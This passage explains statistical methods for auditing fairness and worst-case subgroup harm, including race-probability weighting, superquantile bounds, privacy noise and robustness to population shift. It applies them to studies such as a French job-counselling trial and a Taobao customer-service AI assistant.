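Many auditors want a single answer, so they guess each person's group. A common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, and the bank settled for $98 million. If auditors assign everyone to their most likely group, the results can be badly wrong even when the probabilities are correct.

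*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor who can see only people's addresses assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poor one to group B.

In the first example, the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and refuses everyone in the poor one. It therefore refuses 30% of group A and 70% of group B, a gap of 40 points. The auditor calculates a gap of 100 points, because each wrong label moves a refusal or an approval into the wrong group.

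In the second example, the lender is slightly more generous to group B than to group A in each neighbourhood. It refuses 30% of A and 20% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 80% of A and 70% of B in the poor one. Group B still has the higher refusal rate overall, 55% against 45%, because more of its members live in the poor neighbourhood. The auditor calculates a gap of 46 points, but the actual gap is 10.

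Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights, so that each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 70% A and 30% B. This gives the correct gap of 40 points in the first example and about 18 points in the second, which is closer to the true gap than 46. The method is exact if members of both groups with the same X have the same rate of harm. This is true when an algorithm decides from X alone, because it then treats everyone with the same X the same way.

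In other cases the assumption can hide the discrimination an auditor is looking for. If a lender refuses members of group B more often than their neighbours, weighting attributes some of those extra refusals to group A and understates the gap. In the example of two districts, weighting gives the group a lower rate of harm than everyone else (2.7% against 4.1%), but the same data are consistent with a rate of 33% for the group. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption too unrealistic for most audits, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture everything that connects race with the outcome.

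Chen and colleagues estimated race from neighbourhood alone for about 17 million real mortgage applications. Assigning each applicant the most likely race overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by the probability of each race understated them. Labelling only the applicants whose race was nearly certain made the overstatement worse. Raising the required probability from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%, and the Black and Hispanic applicants who remained lived in the most segregated areas, where approval rates were lower.

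On these data, one method overestimates the gap and the other underestimates it. An auditor can't assume that the true gap will always lie between the two estimates, because both are too high in the second example. An auditor can rely on the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits to contain the true gap, but in that example they range from −14 to +94 points.

### How wide the ranges can be

In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) used a large simulation to measure how wide such ranges are. In their motivating example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census links occupation to ethnicity. The researchers list possible joint distributions of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources, then calculate how fair the bank's model would be under each.

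The test used 1,000 simulated populations, each with its own model, and 25 versions of the two datasets for each population. In 24 of the 25 versions, the datasets differed to some extent on the variable they shared. The range contained the true value in all 25,000 scenarios. The 24,000 scenarios in which the datasets differed are more informative, because the range must contain the true value when the datasets match.

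The ranges for the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions were 56.9 percentage points wide on average. For the ratio of the two rates, the average width was 1.828, even after the researchers dropped cases with ratios above 5. A range that wide will often include both a ratio of 1, which means equal treatment, and ratios that indicate serious discrimination.

Ramineni and colleagues suggest averaging the possible values to get a single estimate. For the difference in rates, this estimate was almost exactly right on average, but only because errors cancelled out across the 25,000 scenarios. The errors had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and an auditor who studies one company can't count on them cancelling.

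A range of possible ratios can still be enough if all of it falls on one side of a legal threshold. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. In a test on census income data, every possible ratio was below 0.8, so an auditor could have flagged possible discrimination without linking anyone's sex to the model's decisions.

All these ranges come from cases with only three variables, each with two values. In the income test, the researchers had to reduce a much richer dataset to this form. The number of unknown probabilities doubles with each added yes-or-no variable, and Ramineni and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. More detailed shared characteristics could narrow the ranges, but the simulation doesn't show by how much.

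### Missing labels and ordinary reruns

Some audits have group labels for only part of the population. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) examines how much the missing labels change an audit's recommendation. The audit compared five ways of training a model on US census data, most of them designed to reduce disparities by race and sex, and recommended one under a fixed rule. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons.

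Much of that apparent effect of missing labels could be the audit's normal instability. When Tomar kept all the labels and repeated the audit with a different random seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, however. Tomar hid labels on the same rows of data, but each rerun with a new seed also drew a different sample of rows. Reruns on fixed data would probably change the recommendation less often, and some of the missing-label settings might then change it more often than a rerun does. Tomar calls this the main threat to the finding.

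With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, more often than in reruns. But two of the methods have no effect without labels, so their predictions were identical to those of ordinary training. The audit broke such ties alphabetically, so it could count a switch between identical models as a changed recommendation. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

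The experiment also hid labels only from the training methods. It always used the true labels to measure each group's results and choose a method. The finding therefore should not reassure an auditor who lacks the labels needed to measure group harm. That auditor still faces the wide ranges that Kallus and colleagues found.

Even complete labels may not reliably identify the worst-served group. When Tomar compared runs that had complete labels and differed only in their random seed, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy changed 58.4% of the time. Tomar recommends that auditors who name a worst-served group also publish how often it changes between seeds, how many people's group is unknown, and whether some groups are missing more labels than others. New York City already requires published bias audits of hiring tools to include the number of people whose group is unknown.

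## How are the bounds estimated, and what have they found?

The floor theorem assumes that each group's true average is known. A real audit has only estimates from a sample, and using them directly tends to make the floor too high. Suppose a company divides its users into 20 equal groups, and an experiment estimates the average effect in each group with a standard error of 1 hour. If the system has no effect on anyone, the true floor is zero for every share of users, but some of the estimates will be above zero by chance. The estimated floor for the worst-affected tenth is the mean of the two highest estimates, about 1.6 hours on average.

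The overall average has no such bias, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The floor calculation picks out the groups with the highest estimates, and these tend to be the ones with the largest upward errors. An auditor who treated the two groups as chosen in advance would calculate a standard error of about 0.7 hours and a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 0.5 hours, so the harm would look statistically significant even though nobody was harmed.

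Smaller groups increase the bias. If the company divides the same users into 100 groups, the standard error in each rises to about 2.2 hours, and the worst ten groups appear to lose about 3.9 hours. Four times as many users would halve the bias. The bias is small when the true differences between groups are much larger than the errors, because noise then rarely changes which groups appear worst.

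### Ranking on one part of the data and measuring on another

Kallus avoids this bias by using different users to choose the worst-affected group and to measure its harm. In terms of harm, the procedure is:

1. Divide the users at random into several parts, say five, and set one part aside.
2. On the other four parts, fit a model that predicts the system's effect from the recorded characteristics. Find the cutoff c that a share α of the predictions reach or exceed.
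3. In the part set aside, take the users whose predicted harm is at least c, and estimate the system's average effect on them.
4. Repeat until each part has been the one set aside, and average the results.

With the 20 groups, the ranking in step 2 is pure noise, so it selects two groups more or less at random. The users in step 3 had no influence on that selection, so their estimated harm correctly averages zero.

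Kallus advises against ranking users by predicting their outcomes with and without the system separately and then subtracting. Many characteristics predict how people fare, but few change what the system does to them, so the subtraction can easily miss differences in the effect. If the experiment gave the system to a random half of the users, the auditor can instead give each user a score of 2Y if they had the system and −2Y if they did not, where Y is their outcome. One user's score is a poor estimate of the effect on that user, but the scores in any group average out to the system's average effect on that group, so any standard regression method can use them to predict effects.

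The estimating formula gives each user in the part set aside a value φ:

φ = c + (D − c)/α if the user's predicted harm is at least c, and φ = c otherwise

D = m(X, 1) − m(X, 0) + (Y − m(X, A)) × (A − e(X))/(e(X)(1 − e(X)))

Here A is 1 for users who had the system and 0 for the rest, e(X) is the probability of getting it, and m(X, A) is a prediction of the user's outcome. The estimated floor is the average of φ over all users, and its standard error is the standard deviation of φ divided by the square root of the number of users. If the share of users who reach the cutoff is exactly α, the c terms cancel and the estimate is the average of D among those users.

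The last fraction in D equals 1/e(X) for users with the system and −1/(1 − e(X)) for users without it. This corrects for unequal chances of getting the system. Suppose the worst-ranked users are 100 new employees, 80 of whom got an assistant, and 100 experienced employees, 20 of whom did. New employees lose 8 hours a week and experienced ones lose 4, with or without the assistant. A raw comparison gives an average loss of 7.2 hours with the assistant and 4.8 without it, a difference of 2.4 hours that the assistant did not cause. Weighting each employee by the inverse of their chance of having the assistant, if they had it, or of not having it, if they didn't, gives an average of 6 hours in both conditions.

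The predictions m(X, A) reduce noise. If an employee was predicted to lose 6 hours with or without the assistant and lost 7 with it, only the unexpected hour enters the correction. In an experiment, the auditor can set m to zero and still get a valid estimate, though usually a less precise one.

Small errors in the ranking misplace only users close to the cutoff, and replacing one such user with another barely changes the average. Halving the prediction error roughly halves both the number of misplaced users and how much each one changes the average. Kallus proves that the interval is therefore accurate in large samples even if the predictions improve quite slowly as more data are collected.

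### When the ranking is poor

Even a badly wrong ranking gives a valid floor. The model still selects a share α of users, and step 3 estimates that group's true average harm. No group of this size can have a higher average than the worst-affected share α. In the earlier company with four occupations, the floor for the worst-affected fifth was 3 hours, the average for translators and sales staff. A poor model might select 200 of the engineers instead, and the estimate would be about 0 hours. That floor is much weaker but still valid, because the worst-affected fifth loses at least 0 hours on average.

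Kallus calls this property double validity. It holds in large samples if either the assignment probabilities or the outcome predictions are correct, and in an experiment the assignment probabilities are known. An auditor who distrusts machine learning can therefore rank users with a simple linear regression, though the resulting floor may be lower than the data could support.

The formula needs more care when there are only a few large groups, because the cutoff may equal one group's average. For the company's worst-affected tenth, the cutoff is the sales staff's average of 2 hours, and 20% of employees are in groups that reach it. The formula correctly gives 2 + (0.2/0.1) × (3 − 2) = 4 hours. But if the auditor estimated the cutoff as 1.5 hours, the result would be 4.5, above the true floor. It is safer to fix the weights in step 2, for example by counting all the translators and a third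 of the sales staff, and then measure that tenth's average.

Kallus adapts the procedure to estimate the ceilings. If nobody's harm exceeds their group's average by more than b, the auditor adds b to the estimated floor. But a poor ranking isn't safe for ceilings, because a floor that is too low makes the ceiling too low. With b = 5 hours, the correct ceiling for the company's worst-affected fifth is 8 hours, but using the model that selected engineers would give 5 hours. For a 90% confidence interval for the true superquantile, the auditor can combine a one-sided 95% lower limit on the floor with a one-sided 95% upper limit on the ceiling.

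### Ties between groups

Outside auditors often have only a table of group averages and standard errors, so they cannot split the sample. They must calculate the floor from the published estimates and allow for the noise afterwards. The usual standard error formulas fail when groups on opposite sides of the cutoff have equal or nearly equal averages.

Suppose two groups of equal size both have a true average of zero, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 1. The estimated floor for the worst-affected half is the higher of the two estimates. It averages about 0.56 and is above zero three-quarters of the time, so an ordinary interval centred on it is misleading. If one group's true average were 10, noise would almost never reverse the order and the ordinary interval would be fine. The auditor doesn't know which situation applies, because the true averages are what the study is trying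 to estimate.

Lambros and Melo propose an interval that is valid in large samples whether or not there are ties. The auditor first constructs a joint confidence set, which contains every combination of group averages that is reasonably consistent with the data. They then calculate the floor for each combination and report the lowest and highest results. A 95% set contains the true averages 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the interval contains the true floor. The interval's lower end is also a lower confidence limit for the superquantile of individual harm.

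This caution makes the interval wide. With 20 groups and no true effects, a typical 95% interval for the worst-affected tenth would run from about −0.8 to 5.6 hours, a width of 6.4 hours, and would correctly include zero. Splitting the same sample in half once would give an interval about 4 hours wide. The joint set can be much smaller if a few parameters determine all the averages, as they would if the effect changed steadily with age.

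The lower end of the interval matters most for showing harm and is usually easier to compute than the upper end. Lambros and Melo warn that ordinary optimisation software may stop too early when searching for the upper end and return an interval that is too short. Their method treats the groups and their sizes as known, and it doesn't cover averages from flexible machine-learning models that converge slowly.

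A simpler method needs only a calculator. The auditor subtracts a margin from every group's estimate and calculates the floor from the resulting lower limits. The margin is large enough that all the limits are likely to hold at once. For 20 groups and 95% confidence, it is 2.8 standard errors. In the example, the lower limit on the floor would be 1.6 − 2.8 = −1.2 hours, slightly more cautious than Lambros and Melo's −0.8.

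### Small tails and privacy noise

The smaller the worst-affected share, the fewer people there are to measure. Suppose an experiment gives a system to half of 10,000 users, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 5 hours. The standard error of the average effect is 0.1 hours for all users, about 0.3 for a tenth of them and 1 for a hundredth. The error is proportional to 1/√(αn), where α is the share and n is the total number of users, so an auditor needs ten times as many users to study a share one-tenth as large with the same precision.

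Privacy protection adds a further cost. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, studies superquantiles of observed losses under differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one record can affect a published result. Changing one record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For losses between 0 and B, Mansouri proves that the smallest achievable error, up to a constant factor and never more than B, is:

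B × (1/√(αn) + 1/(εαn))

The left-hand term in the brackets is ordinary sampling error, and the other is the error added to protect privacy. Suppose a company has records of 10,000 users, each of whom lost between 0 and 40 hours, and wants to publish the average for the worst-affected 1%, or 100 people. One record can change that average by up to 40/100 = 0.4 hours, compared with 0.004 hours for the average over all users. To hide any one person's contribution, the company can add random noise with an average size of 0.4/ε hours, which is 0.4 hours when ε = 1 and 4 hours when ε = 0.1.

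Better methods cannot eliminate this error. When ε = 0.1, changing ten records can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The company's published figure must therefore be fairly similar whether ten people lost 40 hours each or nobody lost any. But those ten people raise the average for the worst-affected hundred from 0 to 4 hours, so errors of roughly that size are unavoidable.

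Mansouri's privacy term grows if the company uses private data to choose among several versions of a system. For M versions, the term is multiplied by about log(2M), so it is roughly 11 times as large when choosing among 1,000 versions as when evaluating one.

Mansouri's result concerns losses the company can observe, so it applies to level harm and not directly to effect harm. Still, if a company adds noise to group averages before publishing them, an outsider who sorts those averages will tend to overstate the floor, just as with sampling error. The company could avoid this by calculating the floor first and adding noise once, to the result.

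### The French job-counselling experiment

Kallus applied his method to the French job-search experiment, a large randomised trial that the economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Marc Gurgand analysed in 2014. He treated the counselling programme run by private firms as if it were already in place and asked what would happen if a public agency's programme replaced it. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months. Some people declined the counselling, so he measured the effect of offering each programme rather than of taking part.

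The public programme raised the share who found work by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. A policymaker might reasonably conclude that the change was harmless or slightly beneficial, and adopt it if it saved money. Because each person either found work or did not, comparing the full distributions of outcomes would have shown nothing beyond the two employment rates.

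Kallus ranked jobseekers using characteristics recorded before the programmes began, including age, education, work experience, family situation, national origin, region, salary target, reason for unemployment and estimated risk of long-term unemployment. He predicted effects with a linear regression and outcomes with a more flexible machine-learning method. He then estimated the floor for every share from 1% to 100%. The true floor can't rise as the share grows, but noisy estimates sometimes do, so he sorted the estimates from most to least harm.

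He found a group of about 56% of jobseekers for whom the average effect was negative at 90% confidence. If the overall gain of 1.22 points is right, the other 44% must have gained at least 2.8 points on average. When he used only four characteristics (age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region), he found no significant risk. If an audit of the same experiment had recorded only those four, it would not have detected the risk.

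The 56% figure is less certain than it sounds, because each of Kallus's intervals has 90% confidence for a single share, and 56% was picked after looking at a hundred shares. He notes that auditors can construct intervals that hold for many shares at once, which would be wider.

A negative average for the group also doesn't mean that the change harmed everyone in it. Only people who would have found work under the private programme could lose a job by switching, and only about a quarter of jobseekers found work under it. So at most about a quarter of all jobseekers could have been worse off, far fewer than 56%. In a group of 1,000, for example, 50 people might miss out on a job they would otherwise have found, while 40 find one they would otherwise have missed. The average effect would be −1 percentage point, although the change made no difference to whether the other 910 found work. If harm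 instead means a lower chance of finding work, the change could have harmed all 1,000 slightly, but the group average can't show whether it did.

*Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) estimates the same tail average of group effects and emphasizes the share of the population at which it crosses zero. In one of its examples, where a negative effect is desirable, the average effect is −0.1, but the tail average for the worst-affected 90% of the study population is 0.184. The remaining 10% must therefore have an average effect of about −2.7, which makes the overall average favorable even though the treatment was harmful on average for the other 90%.

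### Applying the floor to an AI experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study applying these bounds to a deployed AI system. Kallus, who worked at both Netflix and Cornell University, considers them especially relevant to the experiments that online platforms run before launching a change. Average effects in these experiments are often small, so a change can leave many users worse off even when its average effect is positive. But he adds that little of the data is public.

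Anyone can still calculate a floor from a published experiment that reports effects by group. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that Alibaba gave to customer service agents on its shopping platform Taobao. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired agents, chosen at random, could see the assistant's suggested diagnosis of each customer's problem and its proposed solution. The 3,045 agents in the control group had only the standard tools, a panel of customer information and a searchable library of replies.

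On average, access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and had almost no effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues also divided the agents into fifths by the ratings they had received before the experiment:

| Fifth of agents | Average rating | Ratings of 1 or 2 | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
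| Lowest-rated | +0.812 | −21.5 points | not significant |
| Second | +0.185 | −5.1 points | not significant |
| Third | +0.076 | −2.1 points | not significant |
| Fourth | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Highest-rated | −0.283 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

Among the highest-rated fifth of agents, the rate of repeat contacts rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points. The estimated floor for the average increase among the worst-affected fifth is therefore at least 0.9 points, whatever happened in the other four groups. For comparison, customers returned within three days after 38% of all chats.

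This result is weaker after correcting for having picked the worst of five groups. Ni and colleagues report the increase as significant at p < 0.05 and mark their stronger results p < 0.01, so its standard error is probably between 0.35 and 0.46 points. With five groups, the 95% lower limit is 2.3 standard errors below the estimate. That puts the lower limit on the floor between −0.2 and +0.1 points, so the evidence of harm is borderline.

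Other results make the harm more plausible. Ni and colleagues estimate that among the highest-rated agents, nearly all of the increase came from customers who returned within ten minutes, and the increase in those contacts was significant at p < 0.01. These agents handled several chats at once, and using the assistant was associated with longer absences from each chat and slower replies.

The effects on ratings look larger, but they are harder to trust. Some agents were in the highest-rated fifth partly because they had been lucky with their customers, and their ratings would have fallen even without the assistant. Comparing them with control agents in the same fifth would remove this bias. But the statistical model Ni and colleagues describe appears to use one time trend for all agents, so some of the 0.283-point fall may not be due to the assistant. The results for repeat contacts are less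 vulnerable to this problem because agents were not ranked by them, though agents who were lucky with ratings may have been lucky with repeat contacts too.

The floor is also based on counts of agents, although the people harmed are customers. If the highest-rated fifth of agents handled only 15% of chats, and nothing changed on average for the others, the floor for the worst-affected fifth of chats would be about 0.7 points instead of 0.9. The ratings suggest that the groups contributed unequally to the data. If the fourth group's effect was close to zero, a simple average of the five effects is about 0.16 points, almost four times the published overall effect. An auditor would need the number of chats in each group to calculate a floor for customers.

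Group sizes matter in the same way for the Kenyan experiment with a business assistant. Entrepreneurs who were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the assistant. If they were half of the participants, the estimated minimum average loss for the worst-affected half is nearly 10%, before allowing for sampling error. Otis and colleagues found that the entrepreneurs the assistant helped and those it harmed asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose to follow different parts of it. An auditor who examined only the assistant's answers would therefore have found little difference between the two groups.

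## Do the bounds hold when the users change?

Group averages describe the people an auditor sampled and the version of the system they used. The Taobao experiment, for example, covered recently hired agents for four weeks in early 2024. A floor based on it could fail for today's agents if the mix of groups has changed, perhaps because more of the agents are now experienced. It could also fail if the average harm within each group has changed, which could happen if the company has updated the model or the agents have learned to use it better.

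### When the new mix is known

If the auditor knows the new group shares, a change in the mix is easy to handle. They recalculate the floor with the new shares, which statisticians call reweighting. In the company with four occupations, the floor for the worst-affected tenth depends heavily on the number of translators:

| Mix | Translators | Sales staff | Engineers | Office staff | Floor, in hours lost |
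|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 4 |
| More translators | 9% | 15% | 29% | 47% | 5.6 |
| Fewer translators | 1% | 15% | 31% | 53% | 2.4 |

Reweighting can't account for a group that was missing from the audit. If the company later opens a legal department, the auditor has no average for lawyers to weight.

Reweighting also can't detect a change within groups. Suppose an update cuts the translators' average loss from 6 hours to 1, and nobody changes jobs. The floor for the worst-affected tenth falls to 2 hours, but reweighting still gives 4 because each group's share of users is the same.

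Average effects can differ between places even when researchers try to repeat an experiment exactly. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated social science experiments. They used each site's results to predict those at other sites, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political views. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result much less than 95% of the time, and sometimes did worse than unadjusted intervals.

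### The worst case over nearby mixes

Often the auditor doesn't know what the new mix will be. Lambros and Melo therefore consider every mix within a chosen statistical distance ρ of the audited one and report the worst result. Their simulations use the χ² distance. If w_k is group k's audited share and v_k its new share, the distance is:

D = ½ Σ (v_k − w_k)²/w_k

Both new mixes in the table are at a distance of about 0.017 from the audited one. If a group that made up 10% of users all left, and the other groups kept their relative sizes, the distance would be 0.056. For a group that made up 20%, it would be 0.125.

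In terms of harm, the robust superquantile is the highest value of S_α(h(X)) in any mix within ρ. Finding it seems to require a search over every group's share, but the problem is much smaller. For a fixed trial cutoff b, the mix matters only through the average excess over b. Let m(b) and s(b) be the mean and standard deviation of max(h(X) − b, 0) in the audited mix. The highest average excess within ρ is m(b) + s(b)√(2ρ), as long as this wouldn't require a negative share for any group. The expression is linear in the shares and convex in b, so the auditor can find the worst mix first and the best cutoff second:

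robust S_α = min over b of { b + [m(b) + s(b)√(2ρ)]/α }

For the company's worst-affected tenth and ρ = 0.02, the best cutoff is 2 hours. The excess is 4 hours for translators and zero for everyone else, so m is 0.2 and s is about 0.87. The robust figure is 2 + (0.2 + 0.87 × 0.2)/0.1, or about 5.7 hours. This occurs when translators make up 9.4% of users.

Other distances may not give such a simple formula. Proposition 1 in Lambros and Melo covers them with a convex program that has only three unknowns, however many groups there are. The unknowns are the cutoff and two multipliers, which enforce the distance limit and make the shares add up to 100%.

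The robust figure can't rise above the average of the worst-affected group. In the company, it reaches that limit of 6 hours at ρ of about 0.026, when translators could fill the whole worst-affected tenth. Lambros and Melo measured this loss of information in simulations with 12 groups. At a distance of 0.014, the robust figure for the worst-affected fifth had moved 43% of the way from the ordinary figure to the limit, and by about 0.45 it had reached the limit.

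### A simulated change of population

To test the method, Lambros and Melo returned to their eight simulated markets and moved half the people in the two best-off markets to the two hardest hit. They compare this to widening a programme's eligibility to people it affects more severely. For the worst-affected quarter, group averages from the original population gave an average loss of 0.091 units of utility, but the correct group-based figure for the new population was 0.206.

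The two populations were 0.080 apart, so a bound with a radius of 0.080 was certain to hold. A radius of 0.028 turned out to be enough. The bound is calculated for the mix of users that raises the figure most at a given distance, and the actual change in users raised it less than that.

Lambros and Melo then estimated the original shares from samples of different sizes, drawing 300 samples of each size. With ρ = 0, the estimate was almost always too low, even in the largest samples. The table shows the radius at which 95% of estimates were high enough. For comparison, the last column shows the radius given by their formula for sampling error in the shares alone, ρ = c/(2n), where n is the sample size and c is the 95th percentile of a χ² distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one (c = 14.07 for eight groups).

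| Sample size | Radius needed in the simulation | Radius for sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 150 | 0.09 | 0.047 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The simulation used the exact average for each market, so a real audit would need a further allowance for sampling error in the averages.

### What the robust figure guarantees

Lambros and Melo count an estimate as successful if it is at least as high as the group-based figure in the new population. That is the right test for a regulator who fears false reassurance, but a floor must be no higher than the true loss. In their simulation, the original figure of 0.091 remained a valid floor after the change, because the worst-affected quarter of the new population lost at least 0.206 on average. A floor may become invalid when users shift toward groups that fare better, as in the company with fewer translators.

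To get a floor that holds for every mix within ρ, the auditor needs the smallest group-based superquantile in the set. The calculation replaces the plus sign before s(b)√(2ρ) with a minus sign, and the auditor only needs to try each group's average as the cutoff. For the company's worst-affected tenth, the lowest result is 2 + (0.2 − 0.87 × 0.2)/0.1, or about 2.3 hours. That tenth therefore loses at least about 2.3 hours on average for any mix within ρ = 0.02, provided the four group averages haven't changed, even if the spread within groups has.

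The robust figure of 5.7 hours has no such guarantee. By Theorem 3 in Lambros and Melo, put in terms of harm, the highest superquantile of individual harm in the set is at least as high as the highest group-based one. The theorem is correct, but it compares two worst cases, and the company's actual mix may be neither. If the company ends up with 1% translators and everyone loses exactly the average for their occupation, the worst-affected tenth loses 2.4 hours, less than half the robust figure.

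The same problem affects the buffered share. Lambros and Melo wrongly describe their robust version as a lower bound on the true buffered share for every mix in the set. At a threshold of two hours, the company's robust buffered share is about 44%, but the true share is 30% if the mix stays the same and everyone has their group's average.

The robust figure does give a guaranteed ceiling if nobody's loss exceeds the average for their occupation by more than five hours. In that case, the worst-affected tenth loses at most 5.7 + 5 = 10.7 hours in any mix within ρ. The possible range is then 2.3 to 10.7 hours, compared with 4 to 9 for the audited mix.

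### Subpopulations that reverse an average

In *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, Jeong and Namkoong ask how bad the average effect could be in a new population that resembles part of the old one. Their worst-case subpopulation effect is S_α(h(X)), the same limit that Li and colleagues place on groups defined by chosen characteristics. An ordinary floor is therefore also a worst case over future populations that resemble at least a share α of the original users.

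In the company, S_0.8(h(X)) is exactly zero. The assistant saves an average of 0.4 hours per employee, but that average would fall to zero if 200 of the 500 office staff left and nobody replaced them.

The same idea gives limits for the worst-affected tenth of the new population. If the new workforce is any 80% of the old one, its worst-affected tenth makes up 8% of the original employees. The group-based figure can be at most S_0.08(h(X)), which is 4.5 hours. It could be as low as zero if all the translators and sales staff left.

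Jeong and Namkoong give an example in which the average effect is −0.1 across the whole population but 0.184 across 90% of it. The second figure is an arithmetic error. They specify normally distributed group effects with a standard deviation of 1, which would make it about 0.095. The sign still reverses, but the remaining tenth has an average effect of about −1.9, not the −2.7 that 0.184 would imply.

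Their main application is to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In survey data from 2009, enrolment raised the chance that someone had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks, and the average effect was significant at the 99% level. But the worst-case effect among subpopulations making up 80% of the population was not significant, which suggested that a modest change in the population could make the average effect lose significance. This happened over the following decade, as groups with larger effects, such as recent immigrants, became a smaller part of the population. The evidence is limited because people chose whether to enrol, and because a loss of significance doesn't prove that the effect disappeared.

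A survey experiment on attitudes to public spending gave a more robust result. Americans were more likely to say the government spent too much on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor", and this difference remained significant for subpopulations as small as 20%.

### When the harm within groups changes

Neither ρ nor a worst-case subpopulation accounts for changes in the group averages. The simplest way to allow for them is to assume a limit on how far the averages could move. If an update improves no group's average by more than one hour, the company's floor for mixes within 0.02 falls from 2.3 hours to 1.3.

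Changes in the mix may help indicate how large that limit should be. For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, both the typical difference in recorded characteristics and the difference in average effect that those characteristics did not explain. The second was usually smaller. They explain this with a model in which many small, random influences disturb recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike.

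They limit the pattern to cases where researchers try to keep everything the same, and warn that it may fail if, say, one study recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. A model update deliberately changes the system. It can change how much harm every user experiences even when the mix of users stays the same, so a stable mix isn't evidence that harm is stable.

Experiments on several earlier versions or in several countries are more useful here. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) separate individuals' characteristics from features of the setting, such as the interest rate on a loan. There are usually fewer experiments than features, so the data determine only some combinations of the features' effects. The researcher therefore sets explicit limits on those effects and calculates the range of possible results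 in a new setting.

Their smallest example has two features and is easy to adapt to an AI system. Suppose the company has tested an assistant with neither memory nor voice and another with both, and the average loss was 1.2 hours higher with both. It plans to release a version with memory only. The company can work out the sum of the two features' effects from these tests, but not the effect of each. If neither feature changes the average by more than one hour in either direction, memory alone adds between 0.2 and 1 hour.

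The model assumes that a feature changes the average effect by the same amount for every kind of user. If that is true and the mix of users stays the same, the floor rises by the same 0.2 to 1 hour. But the model can't represent an update that helps office staff and harms translators, the kind of change an auditor of the worst-affected users needs to detect.

Boyarsky and colleagues tested the framework on seven microcredit experiments by predicting the result in each of two countries from the other six experiments. For Bosnia, limiting the size of the effects was not enough to determine even whether household revenue rose or fell. Adding an assumption that higher interest rates don't increase the benefit of credit barely helped. Only when they also assumed that no interaction or squared term mattered more than any single feature did they get a narrow range, 37 to 127, which contained the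 actual estimate of 80. For Morocco, where the actual estimate was 81, the same assumptions gave a range of −1,653 to 4,763.

Even the Bosnian success was fragile. Allowing for sampling error widened the range to about −1,070 to 1,407, which includes zero, and dropping any one of the six source countries also made the sign uncertain. Like Cho and Manski, Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding assumptions one at a time. They also advise choosing the assumptions before the analysis.

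### Choosing ρ

A good way to choose ρ is to start with the company's past records. The auditor can calculate the χ² distance between the mix at one date and the mix at a later date, for many pairs of dates separated by the same length of time as the audit and its intended use. The earlier mix goes in the denominator, because swapping the two mixes changes the distance.

If the mix of users changes at a steady rate, its distance from the audited mix grows with the square of the time between the dates. Suppose translators gain one percentage point of the workforce each year and office staff lose one. The distance is 0.0011 after one year, 0.0044 after two and 0.0176 after four.

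*Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) applies a similar method to data on 180,002 voters in Michigan. The researchers measured the distance between a random fifth of the cities and the rest, repeated this 100 times, and found that about 90% of the distances were below 0.2. An auditor could not use their 0.2 for ρ, because they used a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and included changes in the behaviour of similar people as well as changes in the mix of people. They call the choice of value "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure", since it depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept.

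Past changes are a poor guide when a product is growing fast or entering new markets. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users to a billion. If all the added users came from a group that had been 5% of the total, that group would now make up 24%, and the distance would be 0.38.

A radius that large would protect against almost anything, but the resulting bound would be nearly uninformative. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) aims for a set of populations that captures the expected changes without being too cautious. *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with three groups of equal size and a new population that falls almost entirely in the middle one. A set wide enough to include that population also includes populations almost entirely in either of the other two. An auditor with even a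 rough forecast of the new mix can avoid this by centring a smaller set on the forecast.

An auditor who has no good basis for choosing a single radius ρ can report the radius at which the conclusion fails. The company's floor for the worst-affected tenth stays above zero for every ρ below 0.125. At 0.125, the change in users is large enough that all the translators and sales staff could have left.
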